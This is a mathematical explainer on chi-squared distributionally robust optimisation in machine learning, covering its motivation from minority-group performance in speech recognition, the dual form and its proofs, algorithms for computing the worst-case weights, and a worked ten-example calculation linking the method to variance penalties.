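# Chi-squared distributionally robust objectives in machine learning: how they are computed and what they do for minority groups

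## What does a distributionally robust objective ask of a model?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model for the worst of many possible data distributions, whereas ordinary training uses only the distribution that produced the training data. The developer fixes a set of alternative distributions. Training then searches for the one under which the model's expected loss is highest and adjusts the model to reduce that loss. In the chi-squared version, the set contains every reweighting of the data that is close enough to the original, as measured by the chi-squared divergence.

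Much of the interest in this objective comes from concern for minority groups. A speech recogniser can be accurate for most users but poor for those with a less common accent. Its developers often have no record of who has which accent, but they don't need one to compute a worst case over reweightings.

### Average loss and small groups

Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of a model and $\ell(\theta; z)$ for its loss on an example $z$, a number that is higher the worse the model does. The usual procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or average-loss training, picks the parameters with the lowest mean loss over the $N$ training examples:

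$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; z_i).$$

Now suppose that the data come from $K$ groups, such as speakers of different accents. Group $k$ has its own distribution $P_k$ and supplies a share $\alpha_k$ of the data, so the data distribution is the mixture $P = \sum_k \alpha_k P_k$. The expected loss splits in the same way:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_k \alpha_k R_k(\theta),$$

where the group risk $R_k(\theta)$ is the expected loss within group $k$. The gradient, which gives the direction in which training moves the parameters, splits too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, use this split to explain why automated scoring of school science answers goes wrong for English learners. Each group pulls on the parameters in proportion to its share of the sample, and in their data high-scoring answers by English learners make up less than 1% of all responses.

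A change to the model that lowers the risk of a group with share $\alpha$ by one unit improves the average only if it raises the risk of everyone else by less than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. This limit is 0.25 for a group with a fifth of the data and about 0.01 for a group with 1%. Average-loss training therefore gives up a full unit of improvement for the 1% group if the majority's risk would rise by more than about 0.01. The share matters only when lowering one group's risk raises the other's. If one model can fit both groups perfectly, average-loss training does not need to sacrifice either.

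Ten losses are enough to make these quantities concrete. Suppose that a model has the following losses on ten equally likely examples, eight from a majority and two from a minority:

| Group | Losses | Share of the data | Group risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 | 0.8 | 1.125 |
| Minority | 3, 5 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Everyone | all ten | 1 | 1.7 |

One group has a mean loss of 4, although the overall mean is only 1.7. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call this pattern "representation disparity", meaning a low overall risk together with a high risk for some small group. Speech recognition was their leading example, and it is still a good one. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented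 English, and in each dataset compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points of word error rate, and it shrank significantly over the period in only two datasets.

Averages hide such gaps in evaluation as well as in training. Metzger and colleagues note that accented English makes up 29 of about 1,800 transcribed hours in VoxPopuli, a speech corpus. They also found that error rates on some accents rose by as much as 65 points from one generation of systems to the next. A rise of that size confined to those 29 hours would raise the corpus average by about one point. Their study compares finished systems from different teams, so it cannot isolate the effect of the training loss, and they attribute much of the problem to the choice of benchmarks. In their own technical reports, the systems' developers considered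 accent diversity in only 12 of the 61 evaluations.

If every training example has a group label, group DRO can address the problem directly by minimising the highest group risk, $\max_k R_k(\theta)$. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to large neural networks. The method needs the labels only during training. Researchers usually judge such methods by worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. One of the paper's datasets consists of bird photographs with artificial backgrounds, and 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A model trained to minimise average loss classified 97.3% of the test images correctly overall, but 60.0% in its worst group.

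Hashimoto and colleagues assume much less: nobody knows which group an example belongs to, each group's share of the population, or even how many groups there are. They regard this as the common case for deployed systems, because services often do not ask users for sensitive information and it may be unclear beforehand which groups need protection. Without group labels, a developer cannot measure the highest group risk, let alone minimise it.

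### Reweighting the data

The way around the missing labels is to consider reweightings of individual examples. Let $Q$ be an alternative distribution over the same examples. Its weight on an example,

$$L(z) = \frac{dQ}{dP}(z),$$

is the factor by which $Q$ scales the probability of that example under $P$. Weights are never negative, and they average 1 under $P$, because the probabilities under $Q$ must still add up to 1. On $N$ equally likely examples, an alternative that gives example $i$ the probability $q_i$ has the weight $L_i = Nq_i$ there. The expected loss under $Q$ is then just a weighted average of the original losses:

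$$E_Q[\ell(\theta; z)] = E_P[L(z)\,\ell(\theta; z)].$$

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, rewrite the whole robust problem in terms of such weights. A weight can only rescale probability that is already there, so if a corpus contains no recordings of some accent, no choice of $L$ can add them.

If both minority examples in the ten-loss example get weight 2 and the eight majority examples get weight 0.75, the weights still average 1, but the minority's share rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the expected loss rises from 1.7 to 2.275. With two groups, the change in expected loss equals the change in the minority's share times the gap between the group risks, here $0.2 \times 2.875 = 0.575$. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) analyses the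 general case for prediction from tabular data and finds that a change in group shares raises the expected loss most when the change is large, the group risks are far apart, and the high-risk groups gain share.

The chi-squared divergence measures how far a set of weights has moved from 1:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = E_P\big[(L-1)^2\big].$$

Because the weights average 1, this is their variance. It is zero when $Q$ equals $P$, and infinite when $Q$ gives probability to something that has zero probability under $P$. For the weights above, it is $(2 \times 1^2 + 8 \times 0.25^2)/10 = 0.25$. Because the deviations are squared, the divergence rises sharply as weight concentrates on fewer examples. Giving one of the ten examples weight 10 and the rest weight 0 produces a divergence of 9.

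The chi-squared ball of radius $r$ contains all distributions with $D(Q\,\|\,P) \le r$, and the robust risk is the highest expected loss over that ball:

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta; r) = \sup_{Q:\, D(Q\|P)\le r} E_Q[\ell(\theta; z)].$$

Robust training chooses $\theta$ to minimize the robust risk. The worst $Q$ depends on the model, so the weights shift during training as some examples become easier and others harder. At $r = 0$ the ball contains only $P$, and the robust risk equals the average loss. With $N$ equally likely examples, the ball contains every possible reweighting once $r$ reaches $N-1$, and the robust risk equals the largest single loss.

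This definition does not refer to groups, which makes the method appealing but also causes its main difficulty. The distribution of any one group is a reweighting of the whole data, so a large enough ball contains it, and the robust risk is then an upper bound on that group's risk. But the ball also contains reweightings that cut across groups. One majority example above has a loss of 4, higher than the minority's 3, and we cannot tell from the losses alone which of the two comes from the minority. Sagawa and colleagues make this kind of objection to general divergence balls, which they say can lead to overly pessimistic models fitted to implausible worst cases. Group DRO avoids the problem by allowing only mixtures of known groups, but it requires group labels.

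A cap on the divergence gives the constrained form of the objective. The penalised form has no cap and charges for divergence at a price $\lambda$:

$$\sup_Q \big\{ E_Q[\ell(\theta; z)] - \lambda\, D(Q\,\|\,P) \big\}.$$

A large penalty $\lambda$ keeps the worst case close to the average loss, and a small one lets it move towards the largest losses. For fixed losses, a suitable $\lambda$ gives the same worst-case weights as a given cap $r$. The matching $\lambda$ depends on the losses, so a fixed $\lambda$ does not correspond to a fixed $r$ during training. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) studies both forms and a third objective, conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the mean loss of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. It limits each example's weight to at most $1/\alpha$ and does not otherwise restrict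 the variance of the weights.

As written, each of these objectives involves a search over distributions. For the chi-squared ball, an equivalent minimisation over a single threshold, called the dual form, can replace this search.

### Two conventions for the divergence

Some papers include a factor of one half in the chi-squared divergence. Duchi and Namkoong, like Levy and colleagues, define it as $\tfrac12 E_P[(L-1)^2]$ and write $\rho$ for its largest allowed value. The definition above has no half, so the same ball has radius $r = 2\rho$, and their $\rho = 0.5$ is $r = 1$ here. A penalty coefficient $\lambda$ from Levy and colleagues becomes $\lambda/2$ here.

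Some papers use both versions. Hashimoto and colleagues define their ball without the half, but their dual formula uses the constant for the version with it. Putting their radius into that formula therefore gives a ball with twice the intended radius. The bound on group risk still holds, because a larger ball can only raise the robust risk, but it is looser than necessary.

### Where the idea comes from

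The worst-case approach came to machine learning from operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace robust optimisation to Soyster, who in 1973 proposed listing the values an unknown quantity might take, without assigning them probabilities, and choosing the decision that does best under the worst of them. This can be very cautious, because it treats a far-fetched value in the list exactly like a likely one. Scarf had already found a less cautious version in 1958, for deciding how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Scarf's solution guards against the worst demand distribution with that mean and variance.

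Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place the method between two extremes. The problem is ordinary optimisation of an average if the set of distributions contains only the true one, and Soyster's worst-case problem if the set contains every distribution on the possible values. They credit Delage and Ye with the method's name.

A weakness of sets like Scarf's is that very different distributions can share a mean and a variance. With plenty of past data, it makes more sense to start from the observed frequencies and allow only distributions near them. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues developed this approach for a family of divergences that includes the chi-squared in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (2011; journal version 2013), with inventory control and finance in mind. They showed that the resulting problems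 can still be solved with a reasonable amount of computation. They also chose the radius so that the ball is an approximate confidence set for the true probabilities.

For the chi-squared divergence without the half, their rule sets $r$ to a quantile of the chi-squared distribution divided by the number of observations. With ten possible outcomes, 1,000 observations and 95% confidence, that gives $r \approx 16.9/1000 \approx 0.017$. This ball is too small to include the reweighting that doubled the minority's share in the ten-loss example, because that reweighting has a divergence of 0.25, about fifteen times $r$.

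The version that machine learning researchers adopted for minority groups uses the same formula as Ben-Tal and colleagues, but for a different purpose. Duchi and Namkoong distinguish the two. The radius should shrink in proportion to $1/N$ if the goal is a good average on the original distribution, because sampling error shrinks as data accumulate. It stays fixed when the model has to withstand a change in the distribution, including a change in group shares. More recordings in the same proportions would still leave a group with 1% of the data at 1%.

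## How does the worst case over distributions become an ordinary minimisation?

A developer who took the definition of the robust risk literally would have to solve an optimisation problem over $N$ weights just to find out how well one model does, and solve it again after every change to the parameters. The dual form gets rid of the inner problem. For any positive radius $r$,

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta; r) = \min_{\eta}\, F(\theta,\eta), \qquad F(\theta,\eta) = \sqrt{1+r}\,\sqrt{E_P\big[(\ell(\theta;z)-\eta)_+^2\big]} + \eta,$$

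where $(x)_+$ is $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Examples with a loss below the threshold $\eta$ add nothing to the expectation, and every other example adds the square of its excess over $\eta$.

The proof first shows that no distribution in the ball has an expected loss above $F(\theta,\eta)$, whatever the threshold $\eta$. It then gives a threshold and a distribution in the ball for which the expected loss equals $F(\theta,\eta)$.

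### An upper bound for every threshold

Take any distribution $Q$ in the ball, with weights $L$, and any number $\eta$. The weights average 1, so we can subtract $\eta$ from every loss and add it back outside the expectation:

$$E_Q[\ell] = E_P[L\,\ell] = \eta + E_P[L\,(\ell-\eta)].$$

Some of the differences $\ell-\eta$ may be negative. Weights never are, so replacing the negative differences by 0 can only raise the right-hand side:

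$$E_Q[\ell] \le \eta + E_P[L\,(\ell-\eta)_+].$$

The next step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the mean of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares:

$$E_Q[\ell] \le \eta + \sqrt{E_P[L^2]}\,\sqrt{E_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}.$$

It remains to bound $E_P[L^2]$. Expanding the square in the chi-squared divergence gives $D = E_P[L^2] - 2E_P[L] + 1 = E_P[L^2] - 1$, so $E_P[L^2]$ is at most $1+r$ for every distribution in the ball. The right-hand side is then at most $F(\theta,\eta)$.

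The quantity being minimised bounds the robust risk from above for every threshold $\eta$, so a poor choice of $\eta$ only makes the bound looser. Hashimoto and colleagues rely on this when they treat $\eta$ as a setting to tune.

### Weights that reach the bound

The argument used three inequalities, and the bound is exact if some distribution turns all of them into equalities. The first becomes an equality if no weight falls on examples with losses below $\eta$. Cauchy–Schwarz becomes one if the weights are proportional to the excess losses. Since weights average 1, that leaves only one candidate for each threshold:

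$$L^*(z) = \frac{(\ell(\theta;z)-\eta)_+}{E_P\big[(\ell(\theta;z)-\eta)_+\big]}.$$

The third inequality becomes an equality if these weights use up the whole radius, $E_P[(L^*)^2] = 1+r$. Written out, this is a condition on the threshold:

$$\kappa(\eta) := \frac{E_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}{\big(E_P[(\ell-\eta)_+]\big)^2} = 1+r.$$

Such a threshold exists whenever $r$ is below $N/k-1$, where $k$ is the number of the $N$ examples that tie for the highest loss. When $\eta$ is far below all the losses, the excesses differ little relative to their size, so $\kappa$ is close to 1. When $\eta$ is between the second-highest loss value and the highest, only those $k$ examples have any excess, so $\kappa$ equals $N/k$. Since $\kappa$ changes continuously with $\eta$, it equals $1+r$ somewhere in between.

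For larger $r$, the ball contains the distribution that shares all the probability among the $k$ worst examples. The robust risk is then the highest loss, which is also the value of $F$ when $\eta$ equals that loss. The formula therefore holds for every positive $r$. At $r=0$ it holds only in the limit as $\eta$ goes to minus infinity.

On $N$ equally likely examples, the divergence is $N$ times the squared distance between the probabilities $q_i$ and the uniform values $1/N$. The chi-squared ball is therefore an ordinary round ball, cut off where probabilities would become negative, as *Drago* (2024) notes for its rescaled version of the divergence. Starting from the uniform distribution, the expected loss rises fastest in the direction of the vector of losses, so the worst-case probabilities are a linear function of the loss until the ball is large enough for one of them to reach 0. In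 larger balls, the worst-case probabilities are 0 for losses up to $\eta$ and increase linearly above it.

### The same formula from Lagrange multipliers

The direct proof is short because it starts from the right answer. A more general method derives that answer, and it works for every $f$-divergence. These divergences measure the distance of $Q$ from $P$ by $E_P[f(L)]$, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The chi-squared divergence is the case $f(t) = (t-1)^2$. Duchi and Namkoong credit the general result to Ben-Tal and colleagues and to Shapiro's *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Programming* (2017).

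The method puts a price on each constraint. A multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is the price of divergence, and a second multiplier $\nu$ enforces the requirement that the weights average 1. Together they give the Lagrangian

$$E_P[L\,\ell] - \lambda\big(E_P[f(L)] - r\big) - \nu\big(E_P[L]-1\big) = E_P\big[L(\ell-\nu) - \lambda f(L)\big] + \lambda r + \nu.$$

For any weights in the ball, this expression is at least the expected loss $E_P[L\,\ell]$. Its maximum over all non-negative weights is therefore an upper bound on the robust risk. That maximum is easy to find, because no constraint ties the examples together any longer and the best weight for each example depends only on its own loss. In terms of the conjugate function $f^*(s) = \sup_{t\ge0}\{st-f(t)\}$, the lowest such bound is

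$$\inf_{\lambda>0,\;\nu}\Big\{\lambda\,E_P\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\ell-\nu}{\lambda}\Big)\Big] + \lambda r + \nu\Big\}.$$

Shapiro shows that this lowest bound equals the robust risk. The proof requires a set of weights whose divergence is strictly below the limit, and setting every weight to 1 satisfies this whenever $r$ is positive. Kuhn and colleagues prove a similar equality for data on finitely many points, if $r$ is positive and $f$ is continuous at 1.

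For the chi-squared divergence, Ben-Tal and colleagues list the conjugate as $s + s^2/4$ when $s \ge -2$ and $-1$ when $s$ is smaller. Both cases fit into one expression, $f^*(s) = (1+s/2)_+^2 - 1$. Substituting it and writing $\eta = \nu - 2\lambda$ turns the bound into

$$\frac{1}{4\lambda}\,E_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big] + (1+r)\lambda + \eta.$$

The first term falls as $\lambda$ grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at

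$$\lambda^* = \frac12\sqrt{\frac{E_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]}{1+r}},$$

and there it is $\sqrt{1+r}\,\sqrt{E_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]}$. Adding $\eta$ gives $F(\theta,\eta)$ again. The multiplier also has a meaning of its own: at the best threshold, $\lambda^*$ is the rate at which the robust risk rises as the radius grows.

The formula depends on the data only through the distribution of the losses, a property that Shapiro calls law invariance. If the majority's loss of 4 and the minority's loss of 3 in the ten-loss example were swapped, the minority's risk would rise from 4 to 4.5, but the robust risk would stay the same at every radius.

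### The penalised form

The penalised form charges for divergence at a fixed price $\lambda$, so its dual needs no minimisation over the price. It is the last expression in $\lambda$ and $\eta$ without the term $\lambda r$:

$$\sup_Q\big\{E_Q[\ell]-\lambda D(Q\,\|\,P)\big\} = \min_\eta\Big\{\frac{1}{4\lambda}\,E_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big] + \lambda + \eta\Big\}.$$

A direct proof is possible here too. Because $D = E_P[L^2]-1$ and the weights average 1, the penalised objective equals $\eta + \lambda + E_P[L(\ell-\eta) - \lambda L^2]$ for any $\eta$. For a single example with difference $a = \ell-\eta$, the quantity $La - \lambda L^2$ is a downward-opening parabola in $L$. Over non-negative weights it peaks at $L = a_+/(2\lambda)$, with the value $a_+^2/(4\lambda)$. Averaging these peaks gives the right-hand side as an upper bound. The bound is exact if the peak weights average 1, in other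 words if

$$E_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big] = 2\lambda.$$

Since the mean excess falls steadily from very large values to 0 as $\eta$ rises, some threshold always meets this condition.

The worst-case weights have the same shape in both forms and differ only in the threshold, which the penalised form fixes by setting the mean excess and the constrained form by setting the ratio $\kappa$. Levy and colleagues use this connection to derive the constrained dual from the penalised one, by adding the term $\lambda r$ back and minimising over $\lambda$. For fixed $\lambda$ and $\eta$, the penalised dual is an average over examples with no square root around it, which makes it better suited to stochastic gradient methods.

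### What makes the problem tractable

Ben-Tal and colleagues call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time that grows polynomially with its size. They began with decisions that must satisfy a linear constraint under every probability vector in a ball, which amounts to infinitely many constraints. They showed that, for most of the usual divergences, a finite set of constraints is equivalent to this infinite set.

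The dual's first advantage for model training is that it has fewer unknowns. The original problem minimises over the model's parameters and maximises over a distribution on $N$ examples, whereas the dual only minimises, over the parameters and one scalar.

$F$ is also jointly convex in $\theta$ and $\eta$ when the loss is convex in $\theta$ for every example, as it is for linear and logistic regression. Any local minimum is then a global one. The joint convexity holds because $\ell(\theta;z)-\eta$ is convex in $\theta$ and $\eta$ together, and each later step preserves this. Taking the positive part keeps the function convex, and so does taking the root mean square over examples, because the root mean square is a norm that never falls when one of the excesses grows. Adding $\eta$ keeps it convex because that term is linear. Shapiro's version of the argument covers every $f$-divergence and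 includes the multiplier $\lambda$. There the dual is convex because it is an average of functions, each of which is the pointwise maximum of a family of convex functions.

The robust risk is the highest of many weighted averages of convex losses, so it is convex in $\theta$ even without the dual. The dual puts it in a form that standard solvers accept. Hashimoto and colleagues describe a simple method for minimising it. They fix $\eta$, choose the model that minimises $E_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]$, and record the resulting value of $F$. For convex losses this value is a convex function of $\eta$, so a binary search over $\eta$ finds the overall minimum.

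For linear models with suitable losses, the whole problem becomes a second-order cone programme. Such a programme minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints and to constraints that keep the length of a vector below a linear function of the unknowns. Take a linear prediction $\theta^\top x_i$ of a target $y_i$ and let the loss be the absolute error. With one auxiliary variable $u_i$ per example and one more, $s$, for the length of the vector $u$, robust training is

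$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{\theta,\eta,u,s}\quad & \sqrt{\tfrac{1+r}{N}}\;s + \eta\\
\text{subject to}\quad & u_i \ge y_i-\theta^\top x_i-\eta,\\
& u_i \ge \theta^\top x_i-y_i-\eta,\\
& u_i\ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \|u\|_2\le s.
\end{aligned}$$

At the solution, each $u_i$ is the excess of one loss over the threshold. Average-loss training of the same model is a linear programme that also needs one auxiliary variable per example. The robust version adds two scalars, $\eta$ and $s$, and a single cone constraint. The extra computation is modest for a problem of moderate size, but Duchi and Namkoong warn that interior point methods, the standard solvers for such programmes, can be slow when there are many examples and many parameters.

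Neural network losses are not convex in the parameters $\theta$, so training is no longer guaranteed to reach a global minimum. The duality still holds, because it concerns the maximum over distributions for a fixed model, and its proof does not require the loss to be convex in $\theta$. For any network, $F$ is still convex in $\eta$, and its minimum over $\eta$ is exactly the robust risk.

### Computing the worst-case weights

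Sometimes a developer needs the weights themselves, either to see which examples make up the worst case or to compute the gradient of the robust risk. That gradient is the sum of the examples' loss gradients, each multiplied by that example's worst-case probability. The only unknown left in the weights is the threshold, which can be found by sorting the losses.

Suppose for a moment that exactly the $m$ highest losses lie above the threshold. Let $\bar\ell_m$ be their mean and $s_m^2$ their variance, dividing by $m$. The condition $\kappa(\eta)=1+r$ then becomes a quadratic equation with the solution

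$$\eta_m = \bar\ell_m - \frac{s_m}{\sqrt{a_m}}, \qquad a_m = \frac{(1+r)m}{N}-1.$$

The quantity $a_m$ has to be positive. Weights that fall on only $m$ examples have a divergence of at least $N/m-1$, so a small $m$ may not fit inside the ball. The algorithm tries the possible values of $m$ until the threshold agrees with the assumption behind it:

1. Sort the losses from highest to lowest, $\ell_{(1)}\ge\dots\ge\ell_{(N)}$. If $k$ examples tie for the highest loss and $r\ge N/k-1$, give each of them probability $1/k$ and stop.
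2. Go down the list and keep running sums of the losses and of their squares. These give $\bar\ell_m$ and $s_m^2$ for each $m$ without going back over earlier entries.
3. For each $m$ with $a_m>0$, compute $\eta_m$.
4. Stop at the $m$ for which $\ell_{(m+1)}\le\eta_m<\ell_{(m)}$, counting $\ell_{(N+1)}$ as minus infinity.
5. Give each of the top $m$ examples a probability proportional to its loss minus $\eta_m$, and give the rest 0.

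The robust risk is then $\bar\ell_m + s_m\sqrt{a_m}$. The total time is $O(N\log N)$, because sorting takes that long and the rest needs only a single pass through the list. In *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization*, Staib, Wilder and Jegelka (2018) derived an exact sorting method of this kind for choosing a set, such as a list of facility locations, when its value is uncertain. Their worst case is the lowest expected value, so the signs are reversed. Earlier work had solved the inner problem only approximately, but they needed exact weights because the gradient depends on them.

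Bisection is an alternative that needs no sorting. The slope of $F$ in $\eta$ is $1-\sqrt{(1+r)/\kappa(\eta)}$. Since $F$ is convex, this slope never decreases as $\eta$ rises, so neither does $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is below $1+r$ at a trial value, the threshold has to go up, and if it is above, the threshold has to come down. The search can start with the interval from $1/\sqrt r$ standard deviations below the mean loss to the highest loss. Each trial halves the interval and takes one pass through the data.

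Levy and colleagues put the running time of bisection at roughly $N\log(B/\varepsilon)$ for losses between 0 and $B$ and a precision of $\varepsilon$, and they chose it for their own code because it is simple and numerically stable. *Drago* combines the two ideas by sorting once and then searching, which takes $O(N\log N + N\log(1/\varepsilon))$ time. *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) also sorts first, and reduces each search step to $O(\log N)$ time. These differences rarely matter in practice, because computing the gradients of a model with $d$ parameters on $N$ examples takes time of order $Nd$, which for any large model is far longer than finding the weights takes.

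### The ten losses at radius 4

The ten losses from the earlier example, in descending order, are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. With $r=4$, the ball is just large enough to contain the distribution consisting of only the two minority examples. Then $1+r=5$ and $a_m = m/2-1$, so the algorithm can skip $m=1$ and $m=2$.

At $m=3$ the top losses are 5, 4 and 3. Their mean is 4 and their variance is $2/3$, and $a_3=0.5$. The candidate threshold is

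$$\eta_3 = 4-\sqrt{\frac{2/3}{0.5}} \approx 2.845,$$

which lies between the third loss, 3, and the fourth, 2, as it should. The search can stop here. At $m=4$ the candidate would be about 2.382, and the example with a loss of 2 would need a negative weight.

The excesses over the threshold are about 2.155, 1.155 and 0.155, and they add up to 3.464. Dividing each by this sum gives the probabilities:

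| Loss | Group | Probability $q$ | Weight $L=10q$ | $q\times$ loss | $L^2/10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Minority | 0.622 | 6.220 | 3.110 | 3.869 |
| 4 | Majority | 0.333 | 3.333 | 1.333 | 1.111 |
| 3 | Minority | 0.045 | 0.447 | 0.134 | 0.020 |
| 2 and below | Majority | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 1 | 10 | 4.577 | 5 |

This is the check in the primal form, the original maximisation over distributions. The probabilities add up to 1, and the last column adds up to $E_P[L^2]=5$, so the divergence is exactly 4. The expected loss is about 4.577. Two other distributions also have a divergence of exactly 4 but give lower expected losses. Equal weight on the two minority examples gives 4, and equal weight on the two highest losses gives 4.5.

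In the dual form, the squared excesses at $\eta\approx2.845$ add up to 6, so their mean over all ten examples is 0.6. The value is $\sqrt5\times\sqrt{0.6}+2.845 \approx 1.732+2.845 = 4.577$, the same as before. Other thresholds give higher values:

| Threshold $\eta$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.845 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F(\theta,\eta)$ | 5.339 | 4.873 | 4.646 | 4.577 | 4.581 | 4.707 | 5 |

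The curve is flat near its minimum, so a threshold of 3 instead of 2.845 overstates the robust risk by only 0.004. But it also removes all weight from the example with a loss of 3. An approximate threshold can therefore give nearly the correct objective value but noticeably different weights.

Bisection finds the same threshold. The mean loss is 1.7 and the standard deviation is about 1.676, so the starting interval runs from 0.862 to 5. At the midpoint, 2.931, $\kappa$ is about 5.28, which is above 5, so the threshold must be lower. Thirteen halvings shrink the interval to less than 0.001.

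The matching penalty coefficient is $\lambda^*=\tfrac12\sqrt{0.6/5}\approx0.173$. With this coefficient, the penalised form has the same threshold and weights as the constrained form, because the mean excess is 0.346, or $2\lambda^*$. Its value is lower, about 3.885, because it subtracts a penalty of $0.173\times4$ from the expected loss. For small changes in the radius, $\lambda^*$ is also the rate at which the robust risk increases, so going from $r=4$ to $r=4.1$ raises the risk by about 0.017.

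## Which examples gain weight, and what has this to do with variance?

Training lowers the robust risk by following its gradient. By Danskin's theorem, a standard result on functions defined as a maximum, this gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual examples:

$$\nabla_\theta R_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta; r) = \sum_{i=1}^N q_i^*\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; z_i) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L_i^*\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; z_i).$$

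The worst-case probabilities $q_i^*$ depend on $\theta$, yet the formula has no term for how they change. If we fix them at their values for the current parameters $\theta_0$, the expected loss under them is never above the robust risk, because the robust risk is a maximum over the whole ball. The two are equal at $\theta_0$. The robust risk minus this expected loss therefore has a minimum at $\theta_0$, so its gradient is zero there and the two functions have the same gradient.

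This argument requires the robust risk to be differentiable at $\theta_0$, which holds if only one distribution in the ball attains the worst case. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) relies on this for its training method and rules out the case where all losses are equal, because every distribution in the ball is then a worst case. A large ball may also contain more than one worst case if several examples tie for the highest loss, because the probability can be divided among them in different ways.

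A gradient step on the robust risk is therefore the same as a step of average-loss training on a dataset in which example $i$ counts $L_i^*$ times. The weights change as the losses change, whereas two-stage methods such as Just Train Twice set them once, from the errors of a first model. An example with a high weight can still have little influence on the step if its gradient is small, because the weight multiplies the gradient.

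### Weights that rise in a straight line

When the radius is small, the threshold $\eta$ lies below every loss and no example drops out. Write $\bar\ell$ for the mean of the losses and $s$ for their standard deviation. The worst-case weights and the robust risk are then

$$L_i^* = 1+\sqrt r\,\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{s}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{rob}} = \bar\ell + \sqrt r\, s.$$

Both follow from the sorting algorithm's formulas when all $N$ examples lie above the threshold, so that $m=N$ and $a_m=r$.

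The ten losses from the earlier example have a variance of 2.81. At $r=0.25$ their robust risk is $1.7+0.5\times1.676\approx2.538$, with these weights:

| Loss | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 | 1.69 | 1.98 |

Doubling the minority's share to 0.4 uses the same divergence as the worst case but gives a lower expected loss, 2.275. The worst case gives majority examples with a loss of 4 more weight than minority examples with a loss of 3, so the minority's share rises only to about 0.34.

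In the constrained form, the weights depend only on how many standard deviations each loss is from the mean, so doubling every loss leaves them unchanged. In the penalised form, the scale of the losses matters. If no loss is more than $2\lambda$ below the mean, the weights are $1+(\ell_i-\bar\ell)/(2\lambda)$ and the objective is $\bar\ell+s^2/(4\lambda)$, which is the mean plus a multiple of the variance.

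### When examples drop out

In the constrained form, the weight of the lowest loss, $\ell_{\min}$, reaches 0 at the radius

$$r_0 = \frac{s^2}{(\bar\ell-\ell_{\min})^2}.$$

For the ten losses this is $2.81/2.89\approx0.97$. Larger balls push the threshold up through the losses, and the standard-deviation formula starts to overshoot:

| Radius | Loss whose weight has just reached 0 | Robust risk | $\bar\ell+\sqrt r\,s$ |
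|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0 | 3.353 | 3.353 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4.071 |
| 2.89 | 2 | 4.333 | 4.549 |
| 4.56 | 3 | 4.667 | 5.278 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 6.729 |

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the last column is the highest expected loss possible if weights could also be negative, so it is always an upper bound on the robust risk. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) applies the chi-squared ball to language models and includes a lemma that gives the formula as an identity with no limit on the radius. At $r=4$, the formula would give the ten losses a robust risk of 5.05, which is above the highest loss.

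Whether a given radius is small in this sense depends on the model. Suppose a classifier's loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If it gets half the examples wrong, $r_0$ is 1, and at $r=4$ the correctly classified examples have no weight. If it gets 1% wrong, $r_0$ is 99, and at the same radius correct examples have a weight of about 0.8 and errors about 20.9. Easy examples can therefore regain weight during training as the error rate falls.

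### A penalty on variance

There is a reason to care about the spread of the losses that has nothing to do with groups. The average training loss is only an estimate of the expected loss on new data, and it is a better estimate when the losses vary less. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, turned this into a bound that uses only observed quantities. For a fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

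$$E_P[\ell] \le \bar\ell + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(N-1)},$$

where $V$ is the sample variance. With 10,000 examples, a variance of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the two added terms come to about 0.0036. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance, needs a margin of 0.0122.

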